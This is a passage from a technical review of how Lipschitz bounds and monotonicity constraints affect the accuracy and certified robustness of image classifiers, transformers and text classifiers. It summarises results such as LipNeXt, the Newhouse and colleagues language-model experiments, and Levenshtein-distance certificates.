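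This method doesn't work for convolutions, the small filters that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues also proved that a filter acting on a single channel (one grid of values) preserves all distances only if it shifts the grid, possibly flipping the signs. (The proof assumes that values shifted off one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge.) LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel and combines the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0%, compared with 62.2% when no channels were shifted and 79.0% when all of them were. A poor way of combining pixels can therefore lower accuracy by over 20 points even though the bound stays the same.

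Limiting each layer separately also rules out some harmless networks. Suppose one layer doubles the first input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. In *LipKernel*, Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that separate limits can restrict how well a network fits data for this reason, and propose conditions that take neighbouring layers into account.

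### Activation functions that keep the signal

Most image networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it discards information, and a network with tightly limited weights can't compensate for this.

Limiting each layer to a Lipschitz bound of 1 can prevent a network from computing a function that itself meets that bound, such as the absolute value |x|. An unrestricted network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and its second layer adds the two results, which can stretch distances by √2 again. Meeting the bound in both layers requires dividing each by √2, so the network computes |x|/2, which has half the slope of |x|.

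The MaxMin activation function solves this problem by sorting numbers in pairs, with the larger one first. Because it only reorders the numbers, it preserves the vector's length. For example, it turns (x/√2, −x/√2) into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues (2019) proved that networks with such sorting functions can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, although their proof uses a different measure of distance from the one in the certificate.

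Residual layers, which add their input to their output, let designers keep ReLU. In one dimension, the residual layer in CPL, a 2022 design, can compute x − 2 × max(0, x), which equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

The choice among good activation functions now matters little. Hu and colleagues use one in LipNeXt that takes the absolute value of three-quarters of its inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Replacing it with a sorting activation lowered the model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 84.4%.

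### Dividing the scores changes no decision

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a bound of L = 1 doesn't limit a classifier's decisions. If a network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of 50, dividing them all by 50 reduces the constant to 1 without changing any prediction. The safe radii also stay the same, because the margin and L both shrink by a factor of 50.

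This works only for classification. If a network predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, dividing its output by 50 makes the prediction wrong.

Like Yang and colleagues, Béthune and colleagues proved that separated classes allow a 1-Lipschitz classifier that makes no errors. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with random labels to show that such networks can learn very irregular boundaries. Random labels have no pattern, so the network had to memorize each picture's label, and it got 99.96% of them right.

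The argument is about what some network can do, so a particular design may still fall short. Dividing the scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions, but a fixed-size network whose layers each have a constant of at most 1 may be unable to compute that function. The results for LipNeXt without shifts show how large the shortfall can be.

### How margin and temperature set the exchange

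If the bound allows accurate decisions, we need another explanation for the low accuracy of many 1-Lipschitz networks. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of it to the loss function. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which for two classes is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−τM)),

where M is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, and τ is a number that multiplies the scores. Most software sets τ to 1. An unconstrained network can make its scores as large as it likes, so the value of τ hardly matters. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, and so τ affects what it learns.

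Suppose that a training set has nine easy pictures and one hard one, and that training can lead to either of two 1-Lipschitz classifiers.

| Classifier | M on each easy picture | M on the hard picture | Average loss, τ = 1 | Average loss, τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.2 (wrong) | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 (right) | 0.49 | 0.002 |

With τ = 1, classifier A has the lower loss because its larger margins on the nine easy pictures outweigh its one error. With τ = 20, the easy pictures add almost nothing to either loss, and B's loss is far lower. The choice also affects robustness. Certifying a prediction at radius 0.5 requires a margin of 0.71, which A has on nine pictures and B on none. At this radius, A has 90% certified accuracy and B has 0%, while their clean accuracies are 90% and 100%.

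Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by a temperature, τ, so a high temperature favours accuracy. Other researchers divide by the temperature, so a high value favours robustness instead. With well-chosen settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Béthune and colleagues' experiments.

A designer can also train for a margin directly by subtracting a fixed offset from the correct class's score. The loss is then small only when the correct class leads by more than the offset. An offset of L × √2 × ε corresponds to a target radius of ε. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert built a 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending only on the loss function. The 1-Lipschitz layers therefore didn't prevent high accuracy, but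 no single training run achieved both figures.

Two pictures with different labels can't both have a safe radius of more than half the distance between them, which limits how many pictures can have a large margin. In a related result, Lai and colleagues proved that the lower a network's capacity, the larger its average shortfall from a required margin must be. This is consistent with the rescaling argument, which concerns only the network's decisions, not the size of its margins. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss reduces the benefit of enlarging margins that are already large, so training can improve the margins of more pictures.

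A tight Lipschitz bound can reduce even certified accuracy if the loss is unsuitable. In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) observed that minimizing the Lipschitz constant can make the decision boundary too smooth, which lowers both clean and certified accuracy. Adjusting the loss to the constant and the desired margin let them allow larger constants and improve certified accuracy while keeping or raising clean accuracy.

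### What happens as the bound loosens

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with Lipschitz bounds L from 1 to 128 and measured their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a radius of 0.5. With a fixed loss function, raising L has the same effect as multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by a larger factor τ.

| Bound L | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy at 36/255 (%) | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 (%) |
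|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14 | 55.89 | 47.45 |
| 4 | 78.17 | 62.12 | 51.80 |
| 16 | 85.49 | 47.20 | 46.14 |
| 32 | 86.73 | 30.83 | 41.93 |
| 128 | 88.55 | 0.77 | 32.76 |

The model with L = 1 is worse than the one with L = 4 on all three measures. Someone who tested only L = 1 would overstate the accuracy loss by 15 points and get a less robust model. Above L = 4, clean accuracy trades off against certified accuracy. Raising L from 4 to 16 adds 7.3 points of clean accuracy but removes 14.9 points of certified accuracy. Even at L = 128, clean accuracy is 4.4 points below the 92.95% of an unconstrained network in the same experiments.

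With a Lipschitz bound of L = 128, the certificate covers almost no images, but the network still classified about a third of the images correctly under attacks at more than three times the certified radius. The unconstrained network classified only 0.28% correctly under the same attacks. Loosening the bound therefore reduces the certificate's coverage much faster than it reduces measured robustness.

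Chiron and colleagues propose choosing L by calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 80% of the pictures to which it assigns 80% confidence. After each pass through the training data, their algorithm finds the number T that best calibrates the confidences on held-out pictures when the scores are divided by it, and then replaces L with L/T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and the bound tightens. On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same final value, about 34.7.

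The resulting model had 86.59% clean accuracy and 34.52% certified accuracy. With an offset of 3 in the loss, the same procedure gave 76.93% clean accuracy and 63.06% certified accuracy, close to the results for a fixed bound of 4. Calibration offers a consistent way to set L, but the designer still has to choose the offset, which determines how much accuracy is given up. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated bound doesn't necessarily give the highest certified accuracy.

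### CIFAR-10 from 2021 to 2026

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier models. None of the models in this table trained on generated pictures.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CPL (2022) | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
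| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The larger LipNeXt has 10.4 points higher clean accuracy than the 2021 Cayley network and 11.8 points higher certified accuracy at 36/255. Since both improved, the Cayley network must have been less accurate than its level of robustness allowed.

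The AOL network has the lowest clean accuracy in the table but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, where a prediction needs a margin of about 0.6. Compared with the larger LipNeXt, it scores 13.4 points lower on clean pictures and 9.2 points lower at 36/255, but 5.7 points higher at 108/255. This trade is worthwhile only if attacks near the largest radius matter a great deal. The larger LipNeXt is 3.5 points better than the smaller one on clean pictures and 2.0 points better at 36/255, but 2.6 points worse at 108/255. Which model is more accurate can therefore depend on the radius used for the comparison.

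### More data

Hu and colleagues found that making LipNeXt even larger raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to the small size of the dataset. They then added images generated by a diffusion model to the dataset. With the same 256 million parameters, clean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and certified accuracy rose by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. A model with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. Its clean accuracy is close to that of the unconstrained network of Chiron and colleagues, but that network was far smaller and was trained without generated images, so the comparison doesn't show that the constraint no longer lowers clean accuracy.

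Extra data also narrowed the differences between ways of enforcing the bound. In results from Lai and colleagues, seven kinds of layer, all trained with generated pictures, reached clean accuracies of 85.4% to 87.2% and certified accuracies at 36/255 of 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley layers reached 86.7% clean accuracy, 12.1 points more than in 2021. The newer network was also larger and had a different design and loss function, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole gain, but the layer formula clearly wasn't the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

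Prach and Lampert measured the effect of real data by training on parts of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more passes over smaller training sets to keep the amount of computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Extra computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. If the trend for data continued beyond the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, a gain of 20 points would require sixteen times as many, or 800,000. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and it had already shrunk on MNIST.

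*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, suggested that fitting the training data was harder for these networks than generalizing. Their later experiments contradict this for CIFAR-10. After 3,000 passes through the training set without random alterations to the pictures, a 1-Lipschitz network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training pictures, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on the test pictures. Most of the loss on this dataset is therefore a generalization error, as it was in the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues.

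Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, but a standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variation, but a standard network using only these reached about 43%. Much of the information that helps to classify new pictures therefore lies in differences so faint that an attacker can erase them. On pictures containing only components 1–16 and 513–3,072, standard training reached 86% accuracy and robust training only 35%.

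This resembles the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the weak features were accurate but easy to attack. No amount of data could help in that task, but on CIFAR-10 certified accuracy keeps rising with more data. This suggests that robust features exist but take many more examples to learn.

### ImageNet and larger networks

ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder for Lipschitz-bounded networks. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for radii of 36/255 and 1 and compared them with BRONet and LiResNet, an earlier network that controls its bound through a penalty.

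| Model | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean / certified accuracy at 36/255 (%) | Clean / certified accuracy at 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

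A radius of 1 is about seven times as large as 36/255 and requires a margin of 1.41 instead of 0.2. Training the largest LipNeXt for the larger radius lowered its clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%, and the model could certify only 22.4% of the pictures at that radius. A designer who wants protection against larger changes must therefore accept more errors on ordinary pictures and fewer guarantees. Even a radius of 1 is not large for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, because a change of that size, spread evenly over the photograph's 150,528 values, shifts each one by only about two-thirds of a step.

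Larger networks help more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues varied the width (the number of channels) and depth (the number of blocks) of LipNeXt on 400 of the ImageNet classes, with a radius of 1. At a depth of 32, raising the width from 1,024 to 4,096 increased clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped little beyond 32 blocks. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going to 128 blocks raised it only to 26.8%. Among models with a billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

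Both measures improved with width, so the narrower networks must have been too small for the task or too hard to train, and part of their accuracy loss came from their size. This is consistent with the law of robustness, under which a smooth fit takes many more parameters than an ordinary one, although these experiments don't test the law's formula. Enlarging a network also takes a lot of computation. A BRONet with 86 million parameters, trained with generated pictures, certified 40.7% of ImageNet test pictures at 36/255, slightly more than a LipNeXt with a billion parameters trained without them.

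## What do Lipschitz bounds cost in transformers and language models?

Lipschitz bounds are harder to obtain for transformers than for the image classifiers above. Standard attention has no Lipschitz bound, and each residual connection can double the bound of the whole network. Researchers have trained a language model with a bound of 10, but it predicted the next token correctly only about half as often as its baseline.

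### Why attention has no Lipschitz bound

Attention takes a weighted sum of vectors, and it computes the weights from those same vectors. It scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) of a "query" vector from one position and a "key" vector from the other. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that no number L bounds the sensitivity of this operation.

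Their argument works even when each token is a single number and the score of two tokens is their product. Suppose the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. At the first position all scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is the average, 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, the scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, the weights become about 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and the output rises to 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input. With the tokens 0, 100 and −100, changing the first token by 0.01 moves the output by 57.5, or 5,750 times as far. The slope at zero equals the variance of the tokens plus a small constant, so it grows without limit as the tokens spread out.

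Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies its inputs together, and the products grow quadratically. Softmax does not cause this difficulty. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input scores, and reports a measured ratio of 0.4999 on attention scores from the language model GPT-2.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a language model has only finitely many possible inputs, so its inputs are bounded and a Lipschitz bound exists in practice. But Kim and colleagues had already noted that knowing a bound exists doesn't show how large it is. In the example, limiting the tokens to the range from −100 to 100 still allows a slope of over 6,600.

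Their solution, L2 attention, replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and uses the same weight matrix to compute queries and keys. With the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the two distant tokens now have scores of −100 and almost no weight, so moving the first token by 0.1 moves the output by about 0.1. The bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N × log N for Euclidean distance.

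To measure how much a Lipschitz bound hurts performance, Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The score is the average negative log-probability of the correct character, so lower is better.

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
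| L2 | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| L2, divided by its Lipschitz bound | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

Adding layers recovered most of the loss. L2 attention has the best score, but these runs used a fixed learning rate (the size of the training steps), and standard attention failed to train beyond 10 layers under that setting. When Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate schedule, L2 attention with the shared matrix was slightly worse than standard attention. They constrained only the attention sublayers, so these models have no useful bound from input to output.

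### Normalization and feed-forward layers

Most transformers also use layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each token's vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. For example, it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1), which magnifies differences a thousandfold. This factor grows without limit as the entries get closer together. Software usually adds a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, which limits the factor to 1/√ε, ignoring a learned multiplier. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the limit is still 1,000 for each normalization layer.

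LipsFormer, a transformer that Qi and colleagues designed in 2023, replaces each of these parts. According to the systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it normalizes without dividing by the spread, scores tokens by the angle between their vectors, and weights each residual branch. However, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues observe in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) that LipsFormer's official code sets ε to 0 in its attention normalization, which may leave the model with no finite bound.

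Feed-forward sublayers can cause the same problem as attention. Many recent language models use SwiGLU, a feed-forward design that multiplies two functions of the input. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) shows that bounding SwiGLU's Lipschitz constant requires normalizing the inputs and limiting both how far the weight matrices can stretch a vector and how long their rows can be.

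### How the bound grows with depth

With a residual connection, a sublayer h outputs x + h(x). If h has a Lipschitz bound of L, the sum has a bound of 1 + L, and the bounds of successive layers multiply, as *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) explains in its analysis of transformers. Each sublayer with a bound of 1 therefore doubles the total bound, so the 24 sublayers of a twelve-block transformer give a bound of 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. This doubling occurs if h(x) = x, since each layer then outputs 2x.

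Newhouse and colleagues avoid it with a weighted average, an idea they take from Large and colleagues (2024). With N sublayers, each one computes

(1 − 1/N) × x + (1/N) × h(x),

which has a bound of 1 − 1/N + L/N. This equals 1 when L is 1, at any depth. However, with N = 24, each sublayer contributes only about 4% of the result. For a larger effect it needs larger weights, and then L exceeds 1 and the bound grows with depth again.

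They also divide each attention dot product by d, the number of entries in the query and key vectors, instead of the standard √d. If both vectors consist of 64 ones, the dot product is 64, so the attention score is 1 instead of 8. A vector's size here is the root mean square of its entries. If no query, key or value has a size above 1, attention with this scaling has a bound of 1 as a function of all three. For larger vectors, the bound can be as high as the size of the values times the larger of the query and key sizes.

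### A language model with a bound of 10

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters on web text. Their main baseline came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. For the constrained models, they removed layer normalization, used the weighted averages and the new attention scaling, and replaced the activation function, which squared its inputs, with one that has a Lipschitz bound of 1. After every training step, they also capped the norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector (again measured by root mean square). One method, spectral normalization, scales down the whole matrix. Another, the soft cap, acts mainly on the directions that the matrix stretches too much.

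| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Next-token accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 37.4 | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 | 30.1 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5 | 292 |
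| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5 | 160 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 is 18.2 points less accurate on clean data than the speedrun baseline. Its validation loss is 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the baseline. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct next token of about 1 in 156 for the constrained model and 1 in 27 for the baseline.

The model in the last row shows no loss of accuracy, but it trained on four times as many tokens as the baseline. With equal training data, the best constrained model reached 36.5% accuracy, 2.9 points below the speedrun baseline and 0.9 points below the unconstrained Modula baseline. The model in the last row still used less than a third as many tokens as an older, slower baseline by Andrej Karpathy, which needed 8.9 billion to reach the same loss.

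The caps allowed the modified architecture to train stably without layer normalization, and it failed to train when they were absent. But spectral normalization is approximate, and the weight norms exceeded their caps by around 10%, so a certificate would have to use the measured norms.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees

Suppose the model's preferred token scores 10 higher than the runner-up. Dividing this lead by the bound, as in the certificate for image classifiers, gives a safe radius of less than 10⁻²⁶². 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a computer using them can't represent such a small change to an entry near 1, and the guarantee covers no change that an attacker could make. As with image classifiers, rescaling the scores wouldn't change this.

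A bound of 10 is also too weak to protect against attacks on text. Newhouse and colleagues limit the size of each token's embedding, the vector that represents it, to 1. Replacing a token with an unrelated one typically moves its embedding by about 1.4, so the bound allows the output scores to move by about 14. Since the scores have a size of at most about 10, the bound rules out very little.

The exponent is so large because the calculation compounds worst cases. With weight norms of 16, a feed-forward sublayer can stretch a vector by up to 16 × 16/1.13 ≈ 227, where the 1.13 comes from the rescaled activation function. After the weighted average, this raises the limit on activation sizes by a factor of about 10. Attention raises it by about 4.5, so the limit grows about 47-fold per block and reaches roughly 10¹⁸ at the twelfth. The bound for attention contains a product of two such sizes,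 so the twelfth block's attention sublayer alone can multiply the total bound by more than 10³⁶.

The activations stayed far below these limits. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case and that its true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than 10²⁶⁴. That is plausible, but small activations don't prove low sensitivity. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The batch also contained ordinary text, while an attacker would look for unusual inputs. Newhouse and colleagues measured accuracy under attack only for image classifiers.

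### Small models with little or no loss

One of those image classifiers was a simple network with three layers of weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with the soft cap. It matched its baseline's clean accuracy of about 45%, with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 instead of 7,618.8. On 2,000 attacked test pictures, its accuracy fell more slowly than the baseline's as the attacks grew stronger. On unaltered pictures, it gave the correct class a lower probability than the baseline did.

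This comparison changes the training algorithm as well as the constraint. The constrained network used Muon, which limits the size of each update to a weight matrix, while the baseline used the older AdamW. In about 2,400 training runs on images and text, Muon reached lower losses at lower bounds than AdamW, so part of the improvement may come from the algorithm. An accuracy of 45% is also far below the 85% that LipNeXt reached with a bound of 1, and a network this weak may have little accuracy to lose.

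The other example is a transformer with 2 million parameters that predicts characters in Shakespeare's works. With a bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29, better than the 1.47 of Karpathy's published baseline. Loosening the bound to about 6 reduced the loss to 1.20. The baseline was larger and trained for 5,000 steps instead of 2,000, but it used AdamW, and Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be carefully tuned. A small transformer can therefore work well under a tight bound, but measuring how much the bound reduces clean performance would require an unconstrained model tuned with the same care.

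More recent work uses similar constraints mainly to improve training. Pethick's optimizer, which applies the limits derived for SwiGLU, trained a small language model faster than Muon did. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that a "Lipschitz-optimizer" helps language models learn artificial languages unlike any human one. Looser control can work even better. *MuonGS* (2026) lets weight norms grow slowly instead of fixing them, and in long runs its dense models needed up to about 15% fewer tokens to reach the same loss. But even when individual matrices are limited, the bound on the whole model can be too large to be useful, as the figure of 10²⁶⁴ shows. Brau and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz transformers are currently better suited to stable training than to certification.

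### Can a Lipschitz transformer represent the right function?

The 18-point loss might mean that transformers with a tight bound can't represent a good language model, or that training doesn't find one. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, address the first possibility. Each layer of their transformer takes a step downhill on a convex (bowl-shaped) function g:

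new x = x − η × (slope of g at x).

In one dimension, the step has a slope of 1 − η × (curvature of g). If the curvature lies between 0 and K and η is at most 2/K, this slope stays between −1 and 1, so the layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1. For the attention layer, the curvature is a weighted variance of the tokens after multiplication by a matrix. The same kind of quantity makes standard attention so sensitive, but here a small enough η keeps the bound at 1. If the transformed tokens can be as large as 100, their variance can reach 10,000, so η must be at most 0.0002.

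Furuya and colleagues proved that such transformers can approximate a wide class of functions as closely as desired, for any number of tokens. The inputs must be bounded, and the target function must output a single number. That number must change by no more than the token being processed changes, and by at most C times as much as the context changes, for some fixed C. The proof first shows that, for any two inputs and any two values the bounds permit there, some transformer in the family outputs those values. It then combines such transformers by taking maxima and minima, which preserve the bounds, until the result is close to the target everywhere.

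This last step limits the theorem to functions with one output, because two vectors have no natural maximum. A language model, however, outputs a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The theorem also doesn't show whether a slowly changing function can predict language well, or whether training would find one. Another practical obstacle is that η depends on the range of inputs that reaches each layer, which is hard to estimate. The result removes one general objection to Lipschitz transformers, but it doesn't explain the 18-point loss.

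### Certificates for character edits

An attacker can insert, delete or replace characters in a text, so a useful certificate should count these edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of such edits needed to turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bound how much each edit can change a text classifier's margin. If the margin is 2.3 and each edit can change it by at most 1, two edits cannot change the classification.

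Their classifiers are small convolutional networks that read individual characters. Each network divides every layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which keeps the total bound at 1. For each dataset, they trained networks with three ways of measuring vector length, and this table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy for one edit.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, one edit (%) | Certified, one edit (%) | Certified, two edits (%) |
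|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of short texts) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the exact robust accuracy for one edit by testing every possible edit, up to 85,686 per text on AG-News. The certificates are loose by comparison, covering only 38.8 of the 62.1 points of robust accuracy on that dataset. However, testing every edit took about 29 seconds per AG-News text, while the certificate took about 0.01 seconds. Exhaustive testing was impractical for two edits.

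On SST-2, constraining the networks to be 1-Lipschitz lowered their clean accuracy by 20 to 26 points, from between 86.1% and 89.0% to between 62.8% and 66.6%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right 55.7% of the time on this dataset. Since no edit can change its answer, its certified accuracy is also 55.7%, far higher than that of the 1-Lipschitz networks. Penalizing the Lipschitz constant instead of fixing it didn't help. One penalized network kept 81.6% clean accuracy, but its certificates covered only 0.1% of the texts. With a penalty ten times as strong, the network was little better than a constant classifier.

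Besides attention, tokenization makes these certificates difficult to extend to language models. Most models first group characters into tokens, so one edit can change several tokens, and a certificate would also need a bound for this step. Other methods can certify transformers, but only against narrower changes, such as replacing words with listed synonyms. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote, can handle insertions and deletions, but its guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

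## What does monotonicity cost?

Monotonicity limits which way the output can change, but not by how much. That is enough to stop an attacker who can change the inputs in only one direction, as in malware detection, although monotone detectors miss more malware on ordinary files. In text, an attacker can change the inputs in any direction. The evidence for text comes mainly from the summarization model of Cooper and colleagues.

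### Functions that a monotone network can't compute

A network with non-negative weights and activation functions that never fall is monotone because raising an input can't lower the output of any layer.

The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises an input, but the correct output falls from 1 to 0. No monotone function can do this, so a monotone classifier gets at most three of the four cases right. An ordinary network needs only two ReLU units:

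max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1).

The weight of −2 is what a monotone network lacks. However, a network with non-negative weights can compute exclusive-or if it also receives 1 − a and 1 − b as inputs:

max(0, a + (1 − b) − 1) + max(0, (1 − a) + b − 1).

This function is monotone in its four inputs but not in a and b, so the accuracy lost to the constraint depends on whether something outside the constrained part supplies the negations.

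Non-negative weights also rule out many monotone functions if the activation function is ReLU. ReLU is convex, which means the straight line between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying ReLU to a convex function. The whole network is therefore convex, so its slope can grow as an input rises but can never shrink. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the example of √x, a monotone function whose slope shrinks as x rises. Any ReLU network with non-negative weights, however large, differs from √x by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1, which is no better than the straight line x + 1/8. For the same reason, such a network can't represent a risk score in which each additional warning sign adds less than the one before.

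### Activation functions that level off

The threshold function, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise, removes this limit. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that threshold networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function, but their construction needs one more layer than there are inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are always enough.

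Training can't use the threshold function directly because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so designers have used smooth versions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). These can be hard to train with non-negative weights. Suppose a unit has 500 inputs of 0.5 and weights of size 0.04. If the weights have random signs, the weighted sum is typically about 0.4 away from zero, where the sigmoid's slope is about 0.24. If they are all positive, the sum is 10 and the slope is about 0.00005. Sartor and colleagues point out that a network with non-negative weights can start out saturated, meaning that its units are on the flat part of the curve, and it then learns very slowly.

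Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) found a way to keep ReLU by splitting each layer's units into three groups. One group uses ReLU, another its mirror image min(0, z), and the third a bounded function. The designer also assigns each input +1 if the output should rise with it, −1 if the output should fall, and 0 for no restriction. Only the first layer uses these values, and later layers have non-negative weights throughout, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses this design for simulated particles' internal energy, which must rise with entropy and fall with volume.

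Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded function is unnecessary. ReLU and its mirror image together give

max(0, 1 + min(0, αz − 0.5)),

which is 0 when αz is below −0.5 and 1 when αz is above 0.5. As α grows, this approaches the threshold function. Four layers are therefore enough if their activation functions alternate between levelling off on the left and on the right. Their own layer also removes the restriction on the weights. It computes

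W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The term σ(−x) falls as x rises, so multiplying it by a negative weight makes it rise. The layer is thus monotone whatever signs the weights take during training.

### Larger networks and better constructions

A monotone network may need many more units than an unrestricted one. Mikulincer and Reichman showed that a network with non-negative weights can need at least n threshold units in its first layer to fit n training examples exactly. An unrestricted network typically needs about n/d units when each example has d input values. With 10,000 examples of 100 values each, the monotone network may need 10,000 units where the unrestricted one needs roughly 100.

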